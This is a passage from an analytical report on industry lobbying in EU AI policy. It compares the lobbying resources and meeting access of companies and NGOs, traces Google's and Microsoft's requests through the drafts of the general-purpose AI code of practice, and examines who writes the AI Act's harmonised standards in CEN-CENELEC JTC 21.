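| Hours per consultation | about 620 | about 130 |

Meta has a little under five times as many hours per consultation as EDRi. This ratio depends heavily on the share of time that goes to AI, but not on how many consultations are open or how long people work, which are the same for both organisations. If EDRi spent half its policy time on AI, it would have about 260 hours per consultation. If it spent all of it on AI, it would have 525, still fewer than Meta has with a quarter of its people. The estimate for Meta is probably too high in one respect, because some of its €10 million buys advertising or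 events rather than staff time.

The 130 hours amount to more than three weeks of full-time work, enough for a competent person to write a good reply to most questionnaires. On these assumptions, a group like EDRi can answer all ten consultations properly, especially if it shares the work with its dozens of member organisations. But with three people it cannot also follow a standards committee for several years, brief 27 governments and meet the officials who will read its reply. If four of the ten consultations close in the same fortnight, EDRi also has to choose which to answer, whereas Meta can hire a consultancy.

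Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* reports that during the final negotiations on the AI Act in 2023, Meta sent national governments a 134-page document in four columns. Three contained the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council. In the negotiators' own working document, the fourth column contained the draft compromise. Meta used it for its own proposed wording for dozens of articles, with reasons. An official who liked a proposal could copy it straight into the text. Rights groups can draft amendments too, but few would have the staff hours to cover a whole law in that much detail.

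### Who gets the meetings

EU institutions publish many of their meetings with outsiders, so researchers can measure access by counting them. Corporate Europe Observatory classified the 2023 meetings on AI, and LobbyControl's 2026 report gives two later sets of figures, one from the news outlet Table.Media.

| Meetings | Business | Civil society | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Commission officials, on AI, 2023 (historical) | 84 of 97 (87%) | 12 of 97 (12%) | Corporate Europe Observatory |
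| Members of the European Parliament, on AI, 2023 (historical) | 185 of 277 (67%) | about 10% | Corporate Europe Observatory |
| Commissioners' private offices, all subjects, 2025 | 69% | 16% | LobbyControl |
| Attendees at five Commission "reality checks" before the digital omnibus, 2025 | 114 of 138 (83%) | 9 of 138 (7%) | LobbyControl |

The digital omnibus is the Commission's November 2025 package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the AI Act. Business outnumbered civil society by about seven to one in the 2023 AI meetings and by almost thirteen to one in the workshops.

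The gap is much narrower in written replies. When the Commission consulted on its own lawmaking methods, businesses sent 1.4 replies for each one from civil society groups. Anyone can send a reply, but an official has to agree to a meeting and, for reality checks, usually issues the invitations. The comparison is loose because the subjects differ, but it suggests that counts of written replies understate industry's advantage and that money isn't the whole explanation. A group with three people working on AI could send someone to a workshop if the Commission invited it.

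NGOs' share of meetings with commissioners' offices has also fallen, from 22% under the previous Commission to 16%. A change in the Commission's priorities seems a likelier cause than any drop in NGOs' budgets, since much of its current programme is about reducing burdens on business.

More recent meeting counts for AI alone are harder to find. Technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025, according to Digital Watch. That is about three per working day, and MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reports that AI was the most common subject. These figures have no civil society equivalent. None of the counts includes requests that officials turned down, so they don't show whether NGOs asked for fewer meetings or were refused more often.

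American disclosures don't allow the same exercise, because lobbyists name the agencies and houses of Congress they contacted but not the officials or the dates. For example, the disclosures show that Anthropic's lobbyists approached the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury in the second quarter of 2026, but not how often. One exception is the White House office that reviews draft regulations, which publishes a log of its meetings with outsiders.

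### Is the imbalance a problem?

Companies can reasonably defend their greater involvement on the grounds that they have to comply with the rules and know things about their products that officials need to learn. When 150 European companies objected to the draft AI Act in 2023, they warned of "disproportionate compliance costs". A company that may have to redesign a product has more to say about the details of a rule than a group that only wants the rule to exist, so officials might well end up with worse information if companies and NGOs took part equally.

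Companies seem to spend more on lobbying when government action affects them directly. Axios reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, after which its models went offline and the company scrambled to negotiate. Export controls were among its main lobbying subjects in a quarter of record spending. Much of that money presumably went toward the company's own emergency rather than shaping general rules. Companies also lobby against one another. POGO notes that some favour more oversight, although an advocate it quotes says that "all of the money" opposes regulation.

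The reply is weaker as a defence of the present ratios. People who lose a job or are refused a loan because of a faulty AI system are also harmed, and by Olson's argument they will spend far less on preventing such harm than their combined losses would justify. Companies can be expected to participate more, but that doesn't make their participation proportionate to what is at stake.

Technical knowledge explains only some of the companies' access. It would justify long meetings between engineers and the staff who draft technical provisions, but the 84 industry meetings of 2023 were with senior Commission officials, including commissioners and their private offices, who mostly settle political questions. Meta also used its fourth column to propose legal wording, and expertise in building models gives a company no special authority over how strict the law should be.

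Some organizations outside the AI industry also spend heavily on lobbying. The Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, and the songwriters' body ASCAP spent more on outside lobbyists than Anthropic or Apple did. Both want stronger protection against AI developers that train on their members' work. In Olson's terms, their stakes are concentrated, like the developers'.

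## Who shaped the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI?

Thirteen outside experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI between September 2024 and July 2025. AI companies got several, but not all, of the changes they asked for. Their advantage came only partly from money and staff. They also had influence because the code is voluntary and would have achieved little if they had refused to sign it.

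General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform a wide range of tasks. The AI Act requires their providers to document the models and respect copyright. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because the Act treats those models as posing "systemic risk". According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), these duties are vague because legislators added general-purpose AI late in the negotiations. Formal standards would have taken too long, so they left the details to a code of practice.

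### The drafting process

The European Commission's AI Office opened the process on 30 September 2024 with a plenary meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Lacourt, 2024) describes the four working groups that started in October. One covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered systemic risk: how companies should identify and assess it, reduce it by technical means, and manage it internally. The thirteen experts chaired and vice-chaired these groups and wrote the drafts.

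The first workshop for model providers took place on 23 October, three weeks before the chairs published the first draft on 14 November. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the next two drafts to 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The third draft had 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Participants had 19 days to comment on that draft. The chairs had planned to finish by early May, but the final text came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the legal duties took effect.

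The Commission holds roughly 230 general feedback forms on the code's second draft and 160 on the third, a drop of about 30%. These totals don't show who stopped replying, but a group with one person working on the subject was probably more likely to drop out than a company with a policy team.

### The charge of privileged access

The best-known complaint about the process is *Coded for Privileged Access*, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published on 30 April 2025, before the code was final. Using lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, the two groups argued that AI companies had "structural advantages" from early on.

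The two campaign groups reported that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations to take part, so the usual figure of 1,000 participants probably refers to individuals. Just over 30 organisations, 15 of them American companies, were on the list for separate workshops with the chairs. The other 350 or so could not attend and, according to the groups' sources, never received the minutes that the AI Office had promised to share.

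In the ordinary meetings, participants sent in questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on them, and officials normally took the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments, so most could react only with emojis. They sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before seeing the document under discussion. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, said officials told the groups at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

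Participants also struggled to find allies. The European Writers' Council asked for a list of the individuals taking part and did not get one, so its secretary general wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards. Small groups can partly make up for a lack of staff by dividing the work among themselves, but only if they know who else is taking part.

A Commission spokesperson rejected the charge, telling Kroet in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the process had favoured nobody and that everyone could take part on equal terms. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of the third draft, in which it offered dedicated workshops to model providers and national governments but said only that the chairs planned to invite civil society and downstream industry to additional ones.

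A better defence of the providers' separate meetings is that they would have to follow the code, they knew which tests were feasible, and the AI Act gives them a more central role in drafting than it gives civil society. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Office had included civil society without any legal duty to do so. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Providers were indeed under a tenth of the organisations, but nobody voted on the text, so time with the people writing it mattered more than the number of organisations on each side.

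The evidence of unequal access is fairly strong, at least for the workshops, but the evidence about what companies gained from it is weaker. Corporate Europe Observatory does not say how many insiders it interviewed, and several were anonymous. The participants it names mostly wanted stricter rules or stronger copyright protection, and it quotes none of the chairs, who would know best why they changed the text. The lobbying papers show what companies asked for but not how the chairs reached their decisions.

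Later statements add less support than they seem to. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) endorses the findings, but council officials were among the people interviewed. *Regulating AI Agents* describes the code as significantly shaped by industry participation, but its footnotes on the code include a campaigning opinion article, Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025).

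That article does raise a separate complaint about the last few months. Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Oueslati, who works at the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, wrote in June 2025 that a few leading American companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that, after publication, a group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) complained that most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft while the Parliament was not consulted on major changes. Neither account is first-hand. However, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) reports that working-group experts also said the process became much less transparent around the time of the third draft. If the companies did see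 the text first, they could correct or contest particular words while everyone else had to guess what the draft contained.

### The consultants

The AI Office had also hired outside consultants to manage the process, as Bertuzzi (2024) reported in July 2024 in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models*. The contract went to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

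Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to model providers. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, had bought Intellera. CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included the largest technology companies.

Soon after their report, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they argued the Commission should have rejected bidders with a commercial interest in the rules. The Commission's own tender terms barred conflicting interests that could affect the work.

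How much this matters depends on what the consultants did. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that they organised meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Summarising hundreds of comments could give a consultancy quite a lot of influence over the text, while organising meetings gives it little. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. The campaigners did not show that any summary was slanted.

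The complaint appears to have had no published outcome. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, later listed three ongoing inquiries into AI. None concerned the consultants, but one followed an MEP's complaint about possible gaps between the Act and the code, including on energy reporting. Anjinho closed that inquiry in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

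### Five requests, draft by draft

Germany's lobby register publishes papers that companies send to the federal government, so anyone can compare some of their requests with the drafts. Google's entry, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (Lobbyregister, 2025), includes a two-page paper on the second draft, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. Google sent this paper to the finance ministry on 17 February 2025. The entry also lists a 102-page document that Google had sent to the economy ministry a month earlier.

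Microsoft's entry in the Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), includes a five-page paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. Microsoft sent the paper to the economy ministry on 8 April, nine days after the chairs stopped accepting comments. This was a sensible second route because national governments sit on the AI Board, which also had to approve the code.

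The table combines requests from these papers with those that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes from other Google and Microsoft papers.

| Provision | Before the request | Request | After the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Companies must assess it (second draft) | Google and Microsoft: make it optional | Optional (third draft) |
| Training data from third parties | Companies must carry out copyright due diligence (second draft) | Google: require only "reasonable efforts" | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information (third draft) |
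| Early adequacy assessment | Due four weeks after a company notifies the AI Office of a model (third draft) | Microsoft: delete it | Deleted (final text) |
| Evaluation by outsiders | Required for models with systemic risk (third draft) | Microsoft: make it optional | Still required, with exemptions (final text) |
| Harmful manipulation | Companies must assess it (third draft) | Microsoft: make it optional | Companies must still assess it (final text) |

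The companies got what they wanted in three of the five cases. That isn't their overall success rate, because Microsoft's paper alone has eight main recommendations and other companies sent their own papers.

**The list of systemic risks.** The first draft had a single list of six risks. In the second, the chairs split it into systemic risks, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, and "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording for large-scale illegal discrimination to move to the optional group, and in the third draft it did. (Torchio and Goodgeri describe it as optional already in the second draft, but then the two companies would have had nothing to ask for.)

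Under the third draft, companies had to consider the optional risks only if those risks were reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports.

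The chairs partly reversed this in July. The final text has no optional tier, and companies must check whether a wider range of risks, including those to fundamental rights, could be systemic. But the final safety chapter still names four risks that companies must always assess (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), and discrimination is not one of them. Torchio and Goodgeri are therefore a little generous in welcoming the final text as the end of the hierarchy. Google and Microsoft kept most of what they had gained on discrimination, though Microsoft failed to get manipulation removed from the list.

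A non-profit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The code's second draft required companies to carry out due diligence on datasets they obtained from others. On 17 February, Google asked for due diligence and opt-outs to be subject to "reasonable efforts", and the phrase appeared in the third draft three weeks later. The chairs also replaced a ban on infringing uses of a model with a requirement to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

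This is the closest match between a request and a draft, and the timing fits, but it doesn't prove that Google's paper caused the change. "Reasonable efforts" is a standard legal phrase, Microsoft objected to the same duties, and Google had sent this paper to a German ministry, not to the chairs.

The final copyright chapter only partly continued the shift towards industry. Andrews writes that signatories must not bypass paywalls and must keep their web crawlers (programs that copy pages automatically) away from known piracy sites. The technology trade association CCIA complained that the provisions on opt-outs and copyright complaints had got worse. Authors also had reasons to be unhappy. Torchio and Goodgeri point out that the main duties cover only web crawling, which leaves out, for example, data that a company collects from its own users.

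Google had opposed the second draft's requirement for third-party risk assessments. Microsoft then proposed that the code merely encourage such assessments, and only when a model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess those risks itself, and it could find qualified outsiders. Microsoft had a reasonable legal argument, because a recital of the AI Act allows internal or external testing. The industry blog Project DisCo added that negotiators had rejected mandatory external assessment when they wrote the Act.

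Despite the companies' opposition, the final code requires outside evaluators to test new models with systemic risk and to have access to the most capable versions. A company is exempt if its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. The exemptions could apply widely, since Microsoft was probably right that there are few qualified evaluators. Even so, the requirement is hard to explain if the companies controlled the text.

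**Adequacy assessments.** The third draft required a company to send the AI Office its forecasts of a model's capabilities, the likely risks and its plans for dealing with them. Microsoft objected that the deadline would usually fall before a company had finished training the model, so the information would be incomplete and misleading. That is a fair point about the quality of the information, but an early assessment is meant to warn officials while there is still time to act. Torchio and Goodgeri criticise the final code for giving regulators the full report only when the company releases the model. They also regret the loss of the third draft's whistleblower protections.

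### Why the chairs may have moved

Lobbying is one of at least three explanations for the changes. The new Commission had made simpler regulation a priority before the third draft came out, so officials may have wanted a lighter code whatever the companies wrote. The US government was also pressing for a lighter code. It sent the Commission a letter against the code in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the AI Act's negotiators feared the effect of both company lobbying and pressure from the Trump administration. The companies may have encouraged that pressure, but no company could have applied as much by itself.

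MEPs also put pressure on the Commission, writing in March to express "grave concern" about a text they considered too favourable to Big Tech, according to ANSA (2025). Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, later said that MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final version, but that model providers had also obtained important concessions. Both statements fit the drafts, in which the companies gained most between the second and third versions and then lost some of those gains.

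The companies' greatest source of influence was probably their ability to refuse to sign the code. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU judged the code's success by whether large technology companies signed it, so those companies could weaken it by threatening not to sign. A civil society participant made the same point to Corporate Europe Observatory, saying that a code without the companies would be "a joke".

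No other participants had as strong a threat as the AI companies' refusal to sign. Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, withdrew, and the drafting continued. Other civil society groups considered leaving but feared that the text would become even weaker without them. More money would not have solved this problem. A rights group with as many lawyers as Google could have written better amendments, but its refusal to endorse the code would still have hurt the Commission much less than Google's refusal to sign.

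This leverage had limits. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show compliance in some other way, which takes more work. Nemitz and Oueslati also pointed out that the Commission could adopt a code, perhaps a stricter one, without the companies' agreement. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act has since removed that power, so the companies' signatures will probably matter more in future codes.

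### The companies' view, and who signed

Companies did not think they had won. Google called the second draft overly prescriptive and said it revived ideas legislators had already rejected. Twelve European digital associations described the third draft as encouraging but insufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. CCIA still thought the final text went beyond the Act. Some of this criticism was presumably bargaining, since companies hoping for more concessions have little reason to praise a draft.

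Views of the procedure also varied outside industry. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised its inclusiveness but found its pace and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers. Torchio and Goodgeri, despite their criticisms, conclude that the Commission mostly managed the drafting skilfully and that the code is an acceptable compromise. CAIDP, a civil society group that sat in three of the four working groups, said the third draft moved further from the spirit of the Act on transparency and fundamental rights.

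The code still requires companies with systemic-risk models to set out in advance what level of risk they would accept, test their models, protect them against theft, report serious incidents and publish summaries of their findings. These duties survived the drafting better than the specific duty on discrimination, which at least suggests that groups worried about severe AI risks did no worse here than other civil society groups.

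The Commission and the AI Board approved the code in August 2025. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reports that Google signed the full code, joining OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports that Amazon and Microsoft also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which again suggests that some developers found copyright harder to accept than safety testing.

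Google still had reservations but said that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. Meta refused to sign, as it had announced in February 2025, five months before the final text, so further concessions might not have changed its decision. Most of the other companies signed, which may mean that they had got enough of what they wanted, or only that signing was the easiest way to comply with a law that bound them anyway.

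### The code on marking AI-generated content

The Commission used much the same format for its next AI code, on how companies mark AI-generated content and label deepfakes. It invited participants in September 2025, held the first plenary on 5 November and published a first draft in December. Outside experts again chaired the groups and wrote the text, and companies, academics and civil society organisations took part. The Commission planned for the process to take about seven months, as it originally had for the general-purpose code.

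The Commission set up two working groups instead of four. One covered developers of generative AI, who have to make its output detectable, and the other covered the people and organisations that use it, who have to disclose deepfakes. A small civil society organisation could follow two groups more easily than four. The range of affected companies was also wider, since publishers, broadcasters and advertisers use generative AI too, so the developers of a few large models held a smaller share of the relevant expertise.

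Torchio and Goodgeri had seen this code as a chance for the Commission to improve its procedure. EU law contains almost no rules on how to write a code, so they recommended official drafting guidelines that provide for more transparency and fairer representation. Keeping the same format does not address the main complaints about the general-purpose code. To address them, the Commission would have to publish minutes of any separate meetings with companies, give civil society groups a workshop before the important choices are made, and show everyone the final draft at the same time. None of these steps would be a great burden, though publishing minutes might make companies less candid about their products.

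## Who writes the technical standards behind the EU AI Act?

Experts in the working groups of JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, write the AI Act's harmonised standards, and national standards bodies vote on the drafts. Many of these experts work for companies that will have to follow the standards. Companies that wanted to change the code of practice for general-purpose AI had to persuade thirteen outside experts, but in JTC 21 a company's own employee can write the first draft. Influence there probably depends even more on how many hours an organisation's people can work on the standards.

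### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It left out ETSI, the third European standards organisation, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had gained the most influence there. In 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that had a later deadline but the same technical content. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on their progress, including what they have done to help small firms and societal groups take part.

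Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (January 2025) gives the fullest public account of what it takes to join the drafting through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. It draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards. Participants pay the national body a membership fee, which can matter to a charity but hardly matters to a multinational. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies, and some interviewees said that large companies also pay consultants to represent them in countries where they have no office. One expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents.

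JTC 21 has five working groups. According to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company with an internal policy on the subject can submit it, and everyone else then amends that text. The groups work by consensus, which in standards bodies means the absence of sustained opposition rather than unanimity. To sustain an objection, an expert has to keep attending meetings, and experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending the meetings and consolidating everyone's feedback was a full-time job.

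Once a working group finishes a draft, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry. Anyone can comment through a national body, and the national bodies vote on the draft. Normally the working group then deals with the comments, the national bodies hold a second, formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify the standard. The enquiry is the easiest way for a small organisation to take part, because it requires no travel or years of meetings. But it comes after the working group has settled the structure and most of the wording.

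The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal. It has used the consultancy EY to assess earlier standards, but EY also has people in JTC 21, and the Commission will assess the AI standards with its own staff. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. They found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Seven officials also follow JTC 21 as observers.

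This review guards against a standard that falls short of the law. It does much less to ensure balance, because the committee chooses the answer where the law allows several. For example, the AI Act requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but does not define the word. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that in this way the Act effectively delegates political decisions to the standards organisations.

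### How the national delegations form their votes

The four Annex III organisations, including ETUC, can take part in JTC 21, but only national delegations can vote. Each national body works out its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members, and its delegation takes that position to JTC 21.

A few national bodies publish the membership of these committees. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the members of the French, British and Dutch committees and found that business held more than half the places on each. Civil society held 4% of the places on the French committee and two of the 89 on the British one. The Dutch committee included more branches of the electronics company Philips than civil society organisations.

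Many of these members do very little. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write anything. This makes it easier for a well-prepared newcomer to stand out, but it also lets a company gain a lot of influence over a country's position by paying one person to do the work properly.

Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the position agreed by the national committee, so Microsoft did not control those countries' votes. The post still carries some influence. One JTC 21 expert pointed out that a delegate can abstain in a way that encourages everyone else to object.

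### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory also tried to count the members of JTC 21 itself. It searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who said they belonged to the committee or whom other members described as belonging. A few months later, the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire about their nationality, gender and the interests they represent. The Commission relied on the questionnaire when it replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026.

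| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Questionnaire, as the European Commission reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Began 14 March 2025 |
| People counted | 143, found mostly on LinkedIn | No figure given |
| Business | 54 from companies and 24 from consultancies (55%) | Less than half, by implication |
| Civil society | 13 (9%) | No separate figure given |
| Academia | 23, including think tanks (16%) | No separate figure given |
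| Everyone else | 29 (20%) | No separate figure given |
| Headline | Companies and consultancies are more than half | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents are more than half |

The categories alone could explain the difference. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, 65 people came from outside companies and consultancies. Suppose that seven of the 24 consultants work for themselves and chose "independent" on the questionnaire. The non-business side then has 72 of the 143 people, just over half, although nobody has changed jobs. (This assumes that the 29 people in the "everyone else" row also count as non-business.)

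The samples differ too. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, so the online search missed at least 57. If the total was exactly 200, experts from outside business would be a majority only if they made up at least 36 of those 57. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume that some kinds of expert report their membership more than others. That seems too confident, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while a civil servant gains little from doing so.

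Unequal response rates could produce the same result. Suppose 110 of 200 experts come from business and 90 do not. If 40% of the business experts and 60% of the others answer, the task group receives 44 replies from business and 54 from the others, who then make up 55% of the replies. Such a gap is plausible because people who worry about diversity are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

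Business probably had a majority in early 2025. The Commission acknowledged that January that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In its reply to the Ombudsman, it gave the opposite impression without explaining what had changed. Even if the questionnaire is right, civil society's share could still be 9%, because the headline figure combines it with three other groups, and a professor or a ministry official doesn't necessarily speak for consumers or workers.

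The online count is weaker evidence that large American companies dominate the committee. About 13 of the 54 company representatives, nearly a quarter, worked for US corporations, as many as came from civil society. But the US companies had more people each. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee, while most of the European companies had one.

The Commission defends industry's central role on the grounds that the work requires technical knowledge and that companies are the standards' main users. In its January 2025 answers to Corporate Europe Observatory, it added that societal groups had clearly sent more experts than they do for other safety laws. That may well be true, but those laws mostly concern the physical safety of products such as toys and medical devices. For the AI Act, the committee also has to write standards that protect fundamental rights, so one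 would expect civil society to have a higher share.

### Why nobody can check the counts

A public list of members and their employers would largely show who writes the standards. The European Commission (2025) said that the membership list and the minutes are on a platform for members, and that data protection and copyright prevent wider release. Anyone interested could register with a national body and ask to take part.

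The list gives only the national body that appointed each expert, so it would not show whom the experts work for. The Commission says it holds no official statistics on the members' employers. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

Data protection is a fairly weak reason for keeping employers secret, since national bodies in three countries publish who sits on their AI committees. But publishing employers' names would reveal little about whose interests a consultant from Deloitte or EY was there to defend, because consultants do not have to declare which clients they represent.

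Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude all companies that provide AI systems, and their expertise. This is a good argument against banning people with a commercial interest, but not against making them disclose that interest. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

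### Teams, individuals and the posts they hold

The best research on how these differences in resources affect the work is Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025). Gornet interviewed experts from JTC 21 and found that those from large companies tend to work in teams, because their employers can afford it. Academics and civil society experts often struggled to find the time and money to take part, and many were frustrated. The interviews are good evidence of how people experience the committee, but they cannot show how often a team got its way.

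A company with a team of experts can divide the working groups among them, so that someone is always present when a clause comes up. The team can also make the company's view look like general agreement. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had seen people from seven countries support the same point, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer federation BEUC, had also seen experts from different countries defend comments from the same company.

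Gornet also found that the emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of the technical specialists, who were under pressure to deliver on time. She concludes that standards organisations avoid hard choices about values by keeping their texts general. The main standard on trustworthiness could therefore largely repeat the law. If so, a group that wants a precise limit on discrimination could lose without anyone arguing against it, because the committee never chose a limit.

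Civil society and small-business bodies hold some important posts. Small Business Standards, the Annex III organisation for small firms, convenes Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that convenors have significant power because they decide when a group has reached consensus. Small Business Standards represents businesses, but their interests often differ from Microsoft's.

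ETUC has led the task group on inclusiveness since its creation in January 2023. The consumer organisation ANEC recently became a co-chair and has experts in all the working groups. The Commission also names the children's rights group 5Rights, the equality bodies' network Equinet, and Algorithm Audit as active civil society participants. The task group has proposed measures to make the committee more inclusive, but they are on the members' platform, where the public cannot read them.

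Interviewees from civil society thought their work in the groups was making a positive difference, but Dornier said nobody would know until the votes were over.

### SC 42, the international committee

JTC 21 drew partly on international work. ISO and IEC, the international counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, have their own AI committee, SC 42, and European standards bodies have agreed to give priority to international work where it meets European requirements. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 were highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify editors for seven of these texts, and six were company representatives.

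SC 42 seems harder for civil society to enter than JTC 21. Annex III organisations have no automatic right to attend, and Dornier said that joining would mean doubling their resources. When Corporate Europe Observatory examined the committee, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA convened some of its groups. There is no recent membership count, and a 2004 study that put NGOs at 3% of participants in ISO standards in general is too old to be good evidence about an AI committee.

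Distance also makes it harder for civil society to take part. SC 42 held its October 2025 plenary in Sydney. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which follows both committees for civil society readers, relied on the meeting documents because none of its contributors could attend in person. Many corporate experts sit on both committees and can take an argument from one to the other.

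The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI, suggests that this advantage has limits. An expert on both committees said that large technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for the quality management standard. But 42001 deals mainly with risk to the organisation, while the AI Act deals with risk to people's health, safety and rights. The same expert said the ISO/IEC definition of risk would have let companies weigh human rights against profit.

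The Commission ruled 42001 unsuitable, and JTC 21 agreed to review it line by line and depart from it where necessary, so the companies failed to get the standard adopted whole. The argument still delayed the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay, but Corporate Europe Observatory offers no direct evidence of that, and a dispute of this size could easily take a year without anyone trying to prolong it.

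### The shortcuts of October 2025

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025, but the work ran late. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC approved exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the full working groups would then receive for information and final comments. The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without the formal vote if the vote at the enquiry stage was positive.

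Some experts in the working groups objected, according to ETUC, though the newsletter does not describe their concerns. A drafting group made up of already active experts fairly clearly puts small organisations at a disadvantage, because it favours people whose employers have paid them to attend for years. The other experts lose most of their chance to shape the text before it goes to enquiry.

Dropping the formal vote may matter more. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that if a standard skips the vote, JTC 21 will deal with the enquiry comments in the next version. So if a consumer group first sees a draft at the enquiry and points out a serious flaw, CEN and CENELEC can still publish the draft unchanged. If the Commission then cites the standard, companies that follow it get the presumption of conformity until a new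 version replaces it.

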